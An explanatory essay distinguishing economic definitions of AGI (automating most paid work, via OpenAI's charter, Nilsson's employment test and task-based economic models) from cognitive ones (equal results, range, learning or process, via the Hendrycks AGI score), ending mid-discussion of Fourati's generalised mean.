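# Automating Economic Tasks and Replicating Human Cognition: Two Different Things AI Forecasts Predict

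## What AI forecasts predict, and why one word covers two events

Researchers have published forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, and most of the long-range ones predict one of two events. In the first, machines do most of the work people are now paid to do. In the second, machines have the general cognitive abilities of people, so that they can learn, reason, plan and deal with unfamiliar matters over about as wide a range as a person can. An economist could confirm the first event from payrolls and output without knowing how the machines work. The second event depends only on the machines' abilities, and it could happen before anyone had lost a job because of it.

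Both events are called "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, sometimes in the same document. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, begins with the common definition, a system that matches or exceeds people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. For the rest of the briefing, it uses AGI to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months. The company OpenAI also defines AGI by work, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy institute RAND, concludes that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement among forecasters, though people who share a definition, an employer and the same data still reach very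 different dates. Even so, wording can have a large effect. In one survey of AI researchers, the median forecast moves from 2047 to 2116 when the question is about whole occupations instead of tasks.

### Models, agents and scores

Most current forecasts extrapolate from large language models. A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, which its developers set by having it predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more probable. To write, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. George Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that the training task is specific, but doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

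An agent is a language model that can take actions as well as write text. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or search the web. Ordinary software, called the harness, runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the task is finished or a limit is reached. The harness also determines which tools the model can use, how much of its earlier work it can see, and how many attempts it gets. The same model may do well in one harness and badly in another, so a claim about what a model can do usually applies to that model in a particular harness.

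Reinforcement learning on tasks is a further stage of training in which the model makes many attempts at problems whose results a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass certain tests. The training procedure then makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The method needs something to reward, which is easier to supply in programming and mathematics than in work whose quality shows only after a year or only in a client's opinion.

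A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the percentage that the system gets right. "Human-level" on a benchmark means results as good as those of some comparison group, however the machine achieves them, so its meaning depends a good deal on whether that group consists of specialists or volunteers. Sarma and colleagues caution that the best systems often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release, after which it no longer shows which of them is better. They also caution that test questions have turned up in training data, in which case a high score may partly measure memorization.

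### The two events apart

The table below sorts systems by what they could do, regardless of whether firms use them.

| | Has the general cognitive abilities of people | Lacks them |
|---|---|---|
| **Could do most paid work** | Emulation of a skilled adult's brain, if it runs fast and cheaply enough (hypothetical) | A collection of specialised systems that together cover most occupations (hypothetical) |
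| **Could not do most paid work** | A bright child with no job skills | A pocket calculator; a chess program; a present-day AI agent, though people dispute both placings |

The pocket calculator is the simplest example of task automation, in which a machine does a defined piece of paid work to an acceptable standard without a person doing it. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) retells how the French mathematician Prony came across Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* and realised that he could divide up the labour of calculating logarithm tables as a manufacturer divides up pin-making. A calculator does the arithmetic in such work faster and more reliably than any clerk, but nobody mistakes this for general thought. Musser uses the calculator to distinguish level of performance from breadth, since it is superhuman at arithmetic but can do almost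 nothing else.

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on searching through enormous numbers of positions, a skill that was of no use to it outside the game. Yet according to a history cited in Muehlhauser (2016), a review of past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, the first AI researchers were convinced that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellect. They had some reason to think so, because in people strong chess takes memory, foresight and concentration, which help with much else.

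A bright eight-year-old, by contrast, can follow a story, guess what somebody else is thinking and pick up a new game in a few minutes, but no employer would pay for much of this. Whether the child belongs in the left-hand column depends on which abilities one counts. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik describes young children as flexible, fast learners who are poor long-term planners because their minds are changing so rapidly. The child therefore has an adult's breadth, and perhaps a greater capacity to learn, but lacks some of an adult's abilities. Gopnik also denies that general intelligence exists, in people or in machines, because different problems call for different abilities and some of these interfere with each other. If she is right, the column's heading stands for a list of abilities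 rather than a single quality.

A brain emulation would be a program that copied the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued in remarks that Muehlhauser reproduces that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it exactly. He cautioned that a machine imitating another generally runs much more slowly than the original, and that nobody could program an imitation of the brain without a detailed description of it, which did not yet exist. An emulated accountant that needed a month of computing for each hour of thought would have all the cognitive abilities of an accountant, so it would meet a cognitive definition of AGI. It would not meet an economic definition, because it would be too slow to employ.

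Present-day agents are harder to place than any of these. OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived, or nearly arrived, with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Among the researchers Musser spoke to, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI several years earlier, to the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the entire internet first. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it does nothing he could not do on his own, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. His first remark bears on automating work, since doing what a skilled person could do, but faster, is most of what an employer wants from a machine, while his second is about cognition. Agents are at the bottom right of the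 table because of two judgements, either of which could change without the other. They cannot yet do most paid work, and their profile is jagged, very strong on some abilities and weak on others that people find easy.

None of the five cases falls in the top-right cell, where machines could do most paid work without having people's general abilities, but such a case could still arise. Langlois argues that industry usually automates by redesigning the process, sometimes radically, until a machine with narrow abilities can run it, and rarely by building a machine that works as the craftsman did. He expects redesign to remain the economical approach whatever AI becomes able to do.

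### How one word came to cover both

Many of the first AI researchers had little reason to keep the two events apart, because they hoped to build capable machines by finding out how people think. Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game required no account of human thought, since it judges a machine by whether its conversation passes for a person's. But Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote programs meant to reproduce the steps people take to solve problems. In a 1957 lecture that they wrote together and Simon delivered, they announced that machines that think, learn and create already existed. They also made an undated forecast about cognition, that in a "visible future" the problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied", according to the passage in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020).

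Simon's better-known prediction is that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the sentence to 1965, the year of his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, but Muehlhauser traces it to a 1960 essay and quotes the surrounding passage, which changes its meaning considerably. Simon was distinguishing what machines could technically do from what it would be economical to have them do. He relied on the principle of comparative advantage, under which work goes to whoever is relatively better at it. A manager who types faster than the secretary should still leave the typing to the secretary if the manager's lead in managing is greater. Similarly, machines able to do any job would take the jobs in which their lead over people was widest. People would keep some manual work on rough ground, some services that depend on meeting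 face to face, and some problem solving that has no set procedure.

The essay contains two forecasts. The capability forecast was wrong, since no machine in 1980 could do every kind of work a man can do. The economic forecast did much better. Looking back after four decades, Langlois judged that the essay's account of how people and machines would divide the work had held up remarkably well. Oddly, people remember the capability forecast instead, and they often read it as a prediction that employment would end.

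Others in that period treated the two events as one. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" was twenty years away, give or take a factor of one and a half. He predicted that such a machine would design a better one, that machines would take over science, and that, as a result, "it will no longer be necessary for people to work". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computing systems with the intelligence of an adult human within twenty years. Muehlhauser, who reports both forecasts, found that such hopes had mostly faded by the mid-1970s. The next boom came from expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. One of them, R1, had no general ability to think, but it configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the firm an estimated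 $40 million a year.

The term AGI appeared in 1997, in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. Gubrud's definition, which METR quotes in full, has a cognitive half and a practical half. The systems must "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and be able to acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge. They must also be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Gubrud was mostly concerned with the practical half. He feared what fully automated military production would do to the balance between rival states, and he expected wage labour to stop being an organising principle of the world economy. The definition joins the cognitive and practical conditions with an "and", and does not address a machine that meets only one of them.

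The researchers who popularized the term in the following decade were thinking of cognition. They were a small community, and their first workshop, in 2006, drew about 40 people. *Artificial general intelligence*, a collection of papers (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), gives that name to work aimed at engineering general intelligence in the short term. Its opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, contrasts this with "narrow AI", its term for programs that play chess, diagnose illness or do algebra. Temple University's overview of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*, traces the name to the *g* factor, which psychologists proposed to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In *Introduction*, the first chapter of a later volume, Wang and Goertzel define the subject as a general-purpose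 capability that extends to fundamentally new areas, and they don't mention wages or occupations in the definition.

The term's meaning then moved towards work, in steps that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes in Scientific American. The people who first used it were protesting against projects like Deep Blue and wanted broadly capable, humanlike machines. But robots kept failing at things any person can do, such as folding laundry. As this became clear, the common definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and later to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. That last definition still sounds cognitive, but it is close to a description of office work.

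Anyone who reasons from one event to the other now relies on one of three inferences. Forecasters who watch benchmarks infer that a system that passes tests made from professional tasks can take over the work. A second inference is that a system that does the work must think like a human, meaning by processes comparable to those a person uses, because nothing else could produce such results. Sceptics often argue that, because machines do not learn or understand as people do, most jobs must remain beyond them.

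## Automating paid work: tasks, jobs and the economy

An economic definition of AGI measures how much paid work machines could do, regardless of how they do it. The best-known is in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The software developer Simon Willison dates the charter to April 2018 and notes that an archived copy from March 2019 has the same wording, which is still on the company's website. Sam Altman, in *Our principles* (2026), repeats the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but does not define the term again.

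### The charter's definition, phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" means working with little supervision, but OpenAI does not specify how little. One system might finish a month-long project from a one-line request, while another might do an hour's work very well and then need someone to check it before continuing. A firm could do without a supervisor only with the first. OpenAI founders Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" instead in *The OpenAI Mission*. Both wordings use the plural "systems", so a collection of specialised programs could qualify together even if none of them was general.

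OpenAI's phrase "outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that the comparison could be with the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average over everybody, and that some writers seem to mean whole groups of people. A program that keeps accounts better than the average bookkeeper but worse than the best one passes or fails depending on which comparison is used. The phrase also doesn't specify how to measure performance. An employer may well prefer a slightly worse legal summary at a hundredth of the price, but OpenAI's definition doesn't mention price. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that unstated parameters like these largely determine whether a system meets a definition.

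OpenAI's definition of AGI does not specify how to measure "most" work. Suppose an economy has 100 workers who all work the same hours. Sixty are care workers, in three occupations, and earn $20 an hour. Forty are office workers, in seven occupations, and earn $45 an hour. If machines can do all of the office work and none of the care work, they can do 70% of the occupations, 60% of the work measured by wages and 40% of it measured by hours. AGI has therefore arrived in this economy if work is measured by occupations or wages, but not if it is measured by hours. Fletcher and Khan report that Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, counts a job once an employer would hire an AI agent for it without knowing that it was an AI, weights the jobs by money, and sets the threshold at 50%. By his rule, AGI would have arrived in this economy, because the office workers earn 60% of the wages.

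The term "economically valuable work" leaves open what to count. Looking after one's own children is valuable but unpaid, so a measure based on pay leaves it out, while a measure based on hours could include it. Whether to count physical work matters more in practice. METR's definition in the previous section excludes it, and so does the "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, where a judge sets several days of work that a person could do through a computer. For example, the judge might train the machine as a call centre operator and then ask it to take calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does as well as a skilled person. OpenAI's sentence doesn't exclude physical work, so on a plain reading an hour or a dollar of roofing counts as much as an hour or a dollar of programming.

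"Outperform" can naturally be read as a claim about what the systems could do, whether or not firms use them. But the obvious evidence that a machine can do a job is that somebody has stopped employing people to do it. Aguilera Briones applied several families of definition to the generative AI of 2024 and 2025, and found that the economic family could not be used to reach a verdict without evidence that machines were replacing labour. The definition is therefore hard to apply early, since firms may take years to reorganise around a machine that could already do the work.

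### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the early leaders of AI research, had proposed a more careful version in a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test". According to the passage in Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*, AI programs pass if they can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the measure of progress towards human-level AI is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

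Nilsson gave a sample of 22 jobs from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 according to the slides of a later lecture, Nilsson (2008), *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. The sample includes a paralegal, a computer programmer and a proofreader, but also a dishwasher, a home health aide, a roofer's helper and a marriage counsellor. A person could do perhaps eight of the 22 mostly at a computer, so an AI that did remote work perfectly but no other work would score little more than a third. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and his reply was to ask them, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

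The employment test is more specific than OpenAI's sentence in several ways. It counts jobs, includes physical work, and requires only acceptable work, which is an easier standard to meet than outperforming people. The result is a fraction, so nobody has to decide what share counts as "most". But the test oddly gives every job on the list equal weight, so proofreading adds as much to the score as retail sales, which employs vastly more people.

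Nilsson changed the test in the same article. *What is AGI?* (2013), by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, quotes him as proposing to test whether people are able to automate the jobs, regardless of whether they have done so. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. To carry out the test, MIRI suggests drawing up a canonical list of economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. MIRI concedes that this is a little unfair to the machine, because probably no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs.

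Nilsson wanted a general-purpose system that would start with fairly modest built-in abilities and that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. In his abstract, he argues against automating jobs one at a time with special-purpose systems. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) reprints that abstract and adopts his proposal as its practical goal. The fraction of jobs that machines can do does not measure this kind of generality, because a thousand separate programs, each built for one job, would get the same score as one program that had learned a thousand jobs.

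### What happens when the work changes

Any measure that uses current wages has a further problem, because automation changes those wages. The computer scientist Julian Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, argues that when machines outperform people at some kind of work, that work becomes less valuable, and people mostly leave it and find something else to do. A thousand years ago, nobody could have imagined that few people would farm and that many would be management consultants, rheumatologists or software developers. Togelius adds that a language model sent to the distant past, with a computer and a large battery, would be of little economic use because it could not milk cows or bring in the wheat. He concludes that the economic definition of AGI is relative to a time and a culture.

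The economy of 100 workers shows how awkward this is. Machines that can do all the office work can do 60% of the work by wages, so they would count as AGI. Suppose competition from the machines then pushes the price of office work down from $45 an hour to $20. Office work now makes up only 40% of total wages, so the machines can no longer do most of the economically valuable work and would stop counting as AGI, even though their abilities haven't changed.

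Togelius goes further and finds it preposterous that any technology could be better than people at the work they invented in response to it. History is good evidence that people find new work, but much weaker evidence that they will be better at it than machines. Past machines were narrow, and a combine harvester could not learn another job. The machine Nilsson wanted could, and in *The Future of Work* he answered the argument from new jobs by saying that machines would be able to do many of them too. The survival of human jobs doesn't show that people are better at them either. People can keep jobs in which machines outperform them, by the principle of comparative advantage, which Simon relied on in 1960. The objection therefore succeeds against a measure based on what employers currently pay for, but has much less force against a claim about what machines can do.

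One solution is to use a fixed list of work from a particular date, as statisticians do when they price the same groceries every year. A forecaster would ask when machines will be able to do most of the work that people did for pay in 2026, weighted by 2026 wages. In the economy of 100 workers, the machines' share would then stay at 60% even if the price of office work changed. MIRI's canonical list would also be fixed in this way if it were given a date.

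Fixing the basket of jobs at one date has drawbacks. If it had been fixed when most people worked the land, tractors and combine harvesters would have gone a long way towards satisfying the definition, though nobody thinks a tractor has general intelligence. A fixed basket also becomes a poorer guide to employment over time, because it leaves out work that has appeared since. And because developers would know which jobs were on the list, they could pass by preparing a system for each one, even if no system could learn a job that wasn't on it, which was the ability Nilsson most wanted.

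In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) describe work so generally that they don't have to tie the basket of tasks to a particular date. They assume a fixed set of tasks that people have always done, such as tilling the soil. What changes is the procedure, from manual labour to an ox and plough and then to a tractor with satellite guidance. On this approach, "repair the computer" must count as a new procedure for some older task. This is convenient in a model of growth over many decades, but less useful for designing a test, because a task like "till the soil" is too broad to test until someone specifies which soil and which tools.

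### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation mostly use the task, rather than the job, as their unit of work. In their task-based model, production consists of completing a set of tasks, and a job is a bundle of tasks that a firm gives to one person. Machines take over individual tasks, so whether a job disappears depends on the other tasks in the bundle.

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) give the example of a data scientist whose work has five steps: defining the business question, finding the data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. She asks an AI system for the report, and the system also finds the data and runs the analysis. She checks only the finished draft. They call the data and analysis steps automated because nobody checks the results before the system uses them. The drafting step is augmented,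 meaning that a machine does it and a person verifies it, and the other two steps are manual.

The example separates four things that people often run together:

- **Exposure** is a judgement that AI could do a task or help substantially with it. A rater can make it from a job description, without anyone trying a machine on the work. Here at least the middle three steps are exposed.
- **Task automation**, as with the pocket calculator, means that a machine does the work acceptably on its own. This is true of finding the data and building the analysis.
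- **Job automation** means that machines do everything the occupation requires. It has not happened, because somebody still has to settle the question, approve the report and face the client.
- **Adoption** is actual use. If the data scientist's employer has not bought the system, or forbids it, there is no adoption, however well the machine would do.

Two well-known estimates from the 2010s show how much the results depend on whether researchers assess whole occupations or individual workers' tasks. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to extend the labels to about 700. Three years later, in a paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn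 put the American figure at about 9%. They used a survey in which workers reported what they did, and found that people with the same job title do rather different things. Many workers in occupations rated as high-risk also spent time on tasks that machines could not easily do, such as dealing with other people face to face.

Suppose there are 100 bookkeepers, and 90 of them also spend part of the week advising clients. Judging the occupation as a whole puts all 100 at risk, while judging each worker's tasks may put only ten at risk, even with the same assumptions about what machines can do. Both estimates concern technical feasibility and don't forecast how many people will lose their jobs. Because both came before large language models, they are now more useful as a lesson in measurement than as a guide to which jobs are safe.

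More recent evidence shows a gap between the tasks AI could do, known as exposed tasks, and the tasks people use it for. Demirer and colleagues combined human ratings of exposure with Anthropic's records of which tasks people were using its models for, then looked at where each task came in the order of work. The steps AI carried out formed unbroken runs far more often than they would by chance. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to do the one whose neighbouring steps it also did. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI did fewer of those steps where they were scattered. The American government's occupational database does not record the order of tasks, so Demirer and colleagues had a language model supply it, but they found the same patterns in business processes that practitioners had put in order themselves. The percentage of an occupation's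 tasks that are exposed can therefore be a poor guide to what will happen to that occupation.

Firms may also not use a machine that can do a task because it costs too much. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine produces more of it per dollar than a worker does. A machine that costs $30 an hour and processes ten claims in that time beats a worker who costs $20 and processes five. At $50 an hour the machine would lose, although it would still be twice as fast. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of checking the work matters as much as the cost of doing it. They expect the cost of automating to keep falling with the price of computing, and the cost of checking to fall much more slowly because it depends on human time. This would explain why people first used AI for chat, images and short pieces of code,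 which they can check in seconds. Catalini and colleagues also warn that competition may push firms to use systems whose work nobody has checked. If they are right, adoption doesn't prove that a task has been automated, because the work may not be of an acceptable standard.

### Reliability and the hours left over

Automating each task in a job may not be enough to automate the whole job, because small error rates compound. Suppose a job has twenty steps, a machine gets each one right 98% of the time, and a mistake in any step ruins the result. The chance that all twenty succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the job fails about one time in three. For the whole job to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

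The calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, which is usually too pessimistic. People often make mistakes at work, but they get by because they notice many of them. If the machine caught and repaired half of its own errors, its reliability per step would rise to 99% and the whole job would succeed 82% of the time. An employer can also have somebody check the work, and where those checks go matters a good deal.

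Suppose that the person checking always spots a failure, that the machine then starts again, and that every check takes the same time. If each step is 98% reliable and the only check comes after all twenty steps, the machine needs about 1.5 attempts on average, so the person makes about 1.5 checks for each finished piece. With a check after every five steps, each block usually succeeds the first time, but the person makes about 4.4 checks in all. Letting the machine run to the end therefore takes less human time. At 90% reliability, checking every five steps takes less time, because it requires about 6.8 checks rather than 8.2. This is a simplified version of the mechanism that Demirer and colleagues study. Checking a chain of steps takes the same time however long the chain is, so a firm may give the machine even a step that a person would do better, to avoid stopping for a check. Gradual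 improvement in the machine can also make little difference for some time and then suddenly make it worthwhile to reorganise the whole process.

The steps that people still do also limit how much automation can speed up a job. Suppose machines take over 80% of the hours in a 40-hour job and do that part instantly and at no cost. The person still has eight hours of work to do, so the job goes five times as fast. If the machines are only ten times as fast as the person at their part, they take 3.2 hours, and the total of 11.2 hours is a speed-up of about 3.6. If the machines work instantly but the person spends another eight hours checking the results, the speed-up is 2.5. These are still large gains. A fivefold speed-up could mean that the firm employs one person where it used to employ five, unless customers buy more of the service because it is cheaper. But the firm still needs that one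 person, so it has automated most of the job's tasks without automating the whole job.

### Why the weakest task limits output

Economists use the same reasoning for whole industries and countries. If tasks are complements, so that a firm needs some of each and cannot make up for a lack of one with more of another, Jones and Tonetti write total output Y in terms of the amounts Y₁, Y₂ and so on that the economy produces of each task:

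Y = (Y₁ʳ + Y₂ʳ + … + Yₙʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below one, which makes r negative. Raising quantities to a negative power turns large numbers into small ones and small numbers into large ones. A task that machines perform in enormous quantities therefore adds almost nothing to the sum, and producing more of it barely changes output. The scarcest task dominates the sum and holds output down. If every task but one became infinitely plentiful, output would equal the amount of the remaining task.

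For example, suppose σ is one half, so that r is −1, and there are five tasks, each at a level of 5. Each task contributes one fifth to the sum, so the sum is 1 and output is 1. If machines make four of the tasks infinitely plentiful, the sum falls to one fifth and output rises to 5. If they make those four tasks only ten times as plentiful, output rises to about 3.6. These results match those for the 40-hour job, where machines took on four fifths of the hours.

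Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting matrices, a laborious calculation that computers do very quickly, though people must still decide which matrix to invert. Physical work may be a similar bottleneck. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, starts from the observation that seeing, moving and handling things, which people find easy, take machines far more computation than logic does. His illustration assumes that cognitive and physical work are equally important, and that an hour of physical work takes a machine ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work. If computing power grows by about 22% a year, machines can do all the cognitive work after about 12 years and all the physical work after 92. During the eighty years in between, workers still receive about half of all income. Bara's inputs are rough guesses,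 and a smaller difference in computation would shorten this period. Still, in such an economy machines could pass a remote-work test of AGI decades before they could do Nilsson's list of jobs.

To see how much weak links have mattered so far, Jones and Tonetti studied American growth since 1950. They estimate that 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened if businesses had stopped automating further tasks in 1950, even if the machines they already had kept improving. Their projections depend heavily on how fast automation continues. If AI follows the pattern of the past, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. The figures are preliminary, and they rely on a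 step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic", which was to ask ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint on growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies from the optimists' side. It objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks, and it predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Both sides can accept the formula. If people remain necessary for even a few essential tasks, output stays limited even when machines do most of the work, and an economy could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI without explosive growth. If machines can learn the remaining tasks as readily as they learned the earlier ones, the limit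 disappears. Bayesian Investor traces the disagreement to how general AI's abilities will turn out to be, which counting tasks cannot determine.

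## Replicating human cognition: four things it can mean

A forecast that machines will match human cognition could mean that they will get results as good as a person's, cover the same range of abilities, learn new things as readily, or work by the same mental steps. These four meanings are listed roughly from least to most strict, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next. Two examples help distinguish them: adding two numbers and learning a newly invented card game.

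The biggest difference among these meanings is between "human-level" and "human-like" intelligence. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) defines human-level intelligence as thinking as well as people do, and human-like intelligence as thinking by comparable processes. It calls the two logically independent, because a machine may do as well as a person by quite different means, and a machine organised like a human mind may do much worse. Equal results, equal range and equal learning are all ways of being human-level, while only equal process is human-like.

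### Equal results

A pocket calculator is human-level at addition because it adds two numbers at least as well as any person. In the same sense, a program is human-level at the new card game if it wins as often as a good player, whether it learned the game in ten hands, played ten million hands against itself, or follows a strategy its programmer worked out beforehand.

Turing's imitation game and OpenAI's charter both use results to assess machines, though across a much wider range of tasks than cards. Subasioglu and Subasioglu describe a similar argument that Chen and colleagues recently published in *Nature*. Chen and colleagues argue that the leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence, judged by a series of increasingly demanding performance tests. They concede that nobody can explain in detail how the models acquired their abilities, but they think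 performance should settle the question anyway.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu object that test results confuse a system's ability with its previous exposure to the material. Nobody considers an adult unintelligent for failing questions on a subject she has never studied. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or its training data may not have covered the material, and a model that passes may have seen very similar questions before. They think no improvement in the tests could remove this problem. That seems too strong, since an examiner can at least reduce it by inventing new material. For example, the rules of a card game invented this morning cannot have been in a model's training data, although the rules of many similar games certainly were.

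### An equal range of abilities

A calculator cannot follow a story or recognise a face, so it lacks the full range of human abilities. Judging how much of that range a more capable machine has requires a list of those abilities. The list psychologists use most is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll.

The theory comes from a statistical method called factor analysis. Researchers give many tests to many people and look at which scores rise and fall together. If people who recall word lists well also tend to recall stories well, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes the resulting hierarchy. Dozens of narrow abilities are at the bottom, and these group into broad ones such as reasoning, knowledge, memory and processing speed. The *g* factor, or general intelligence, is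 at the top. Nearly all the major IQ tests now follow this scheme.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) turned the theory into a test for machines. They define AGI as a machine whose mental abilities match or exceed those of a well-educated adult in both breadth and strength. The test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. The table shows the points out of ten they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) for each ability.

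| Ability | An example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out a rule from examples | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Putting a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
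| Long-term memory storage | Recalling the name of somebody met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising a shape after it has been turned round | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech; hearing whether two words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying text, doing sums and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
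| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability divides into narrower ones with their own points. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points, deduction two, guessing what other people believe two, planning one and adaptation one. GPT-5 got half marks for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the other three. The adaptation test comes closest in the scheme to learning a card game by playing it. The test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule and learns only whether each choice was right. Because adaptation is worth only one point, a system could fail it completely and still score 99%. Addition also counts for little. A calculator would get the single point for quick sums, but not the two for arithmetic, which include word problems.

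The zero for memory storage means neither model could retain what it had learned. If someone taught GPT-5 the card game on Monday, it might play well for the rest of the conversation, but on Tuesday it would need to hear the rules again. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers work around this by having the model reread a very long record of earlier material. They call such workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a strength, here working memory, to make up for a weakness elsewhere. They consider rereading inefficient and don't expect it to be enough for tasks that build up weeks of context. This is a reasonable engineering objection, but it fits awkwardly with a definition based on what a system can do. People also keep notes, and if a model played well on Tuesday by consulting its own, the objection would be to its method of remembering rather than its ability to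 play.

Hendrycks and colleagues say their score is not "a direct predictor of automation or economic diffusion". They describe what they call AGI as human-level AI rather than "economy-level AI", because the score leaves out physical skills and the specialised know-how that employers pay for. They use "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and they expect that some important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't measure the share of jobs it could do.

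The figure also does not describe the best current systems. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody else seems to have published scores for 2026 models. Early that year, in *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 in an agent harness would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but he strongly doubted that it would reach 100%. He also suspected that 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to benchmark.

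Another reason to think he may be right is that factor analysis finds abilities by looking at how people differ, so it can easily miss an ability that nearly all adults share to about the same degree. For example, people's scores might not vary much on keeping track of why they went into a room or noticing that a conversation has gone wrong. A test designer who wants to tell people apart can ignore these abilities, even though a machine could lack them altogether.

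### Equal weights and human tests

Combining ten scores into one number requires weights, and critics have objected to weighting the scores equally. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, compares a system that scores zero on long-term memory storage with one that scores zero on speed. Both lose ten points, but Reynolds thinks the first lacks something essential to intelligence while the second is merely slow. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to give priority to breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% in total and still have a kind of amnesia because it has no memory storage. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

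Fourati's objection is to averaging itself, since in an ordinary average strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. He replaces it with the generalised mean:

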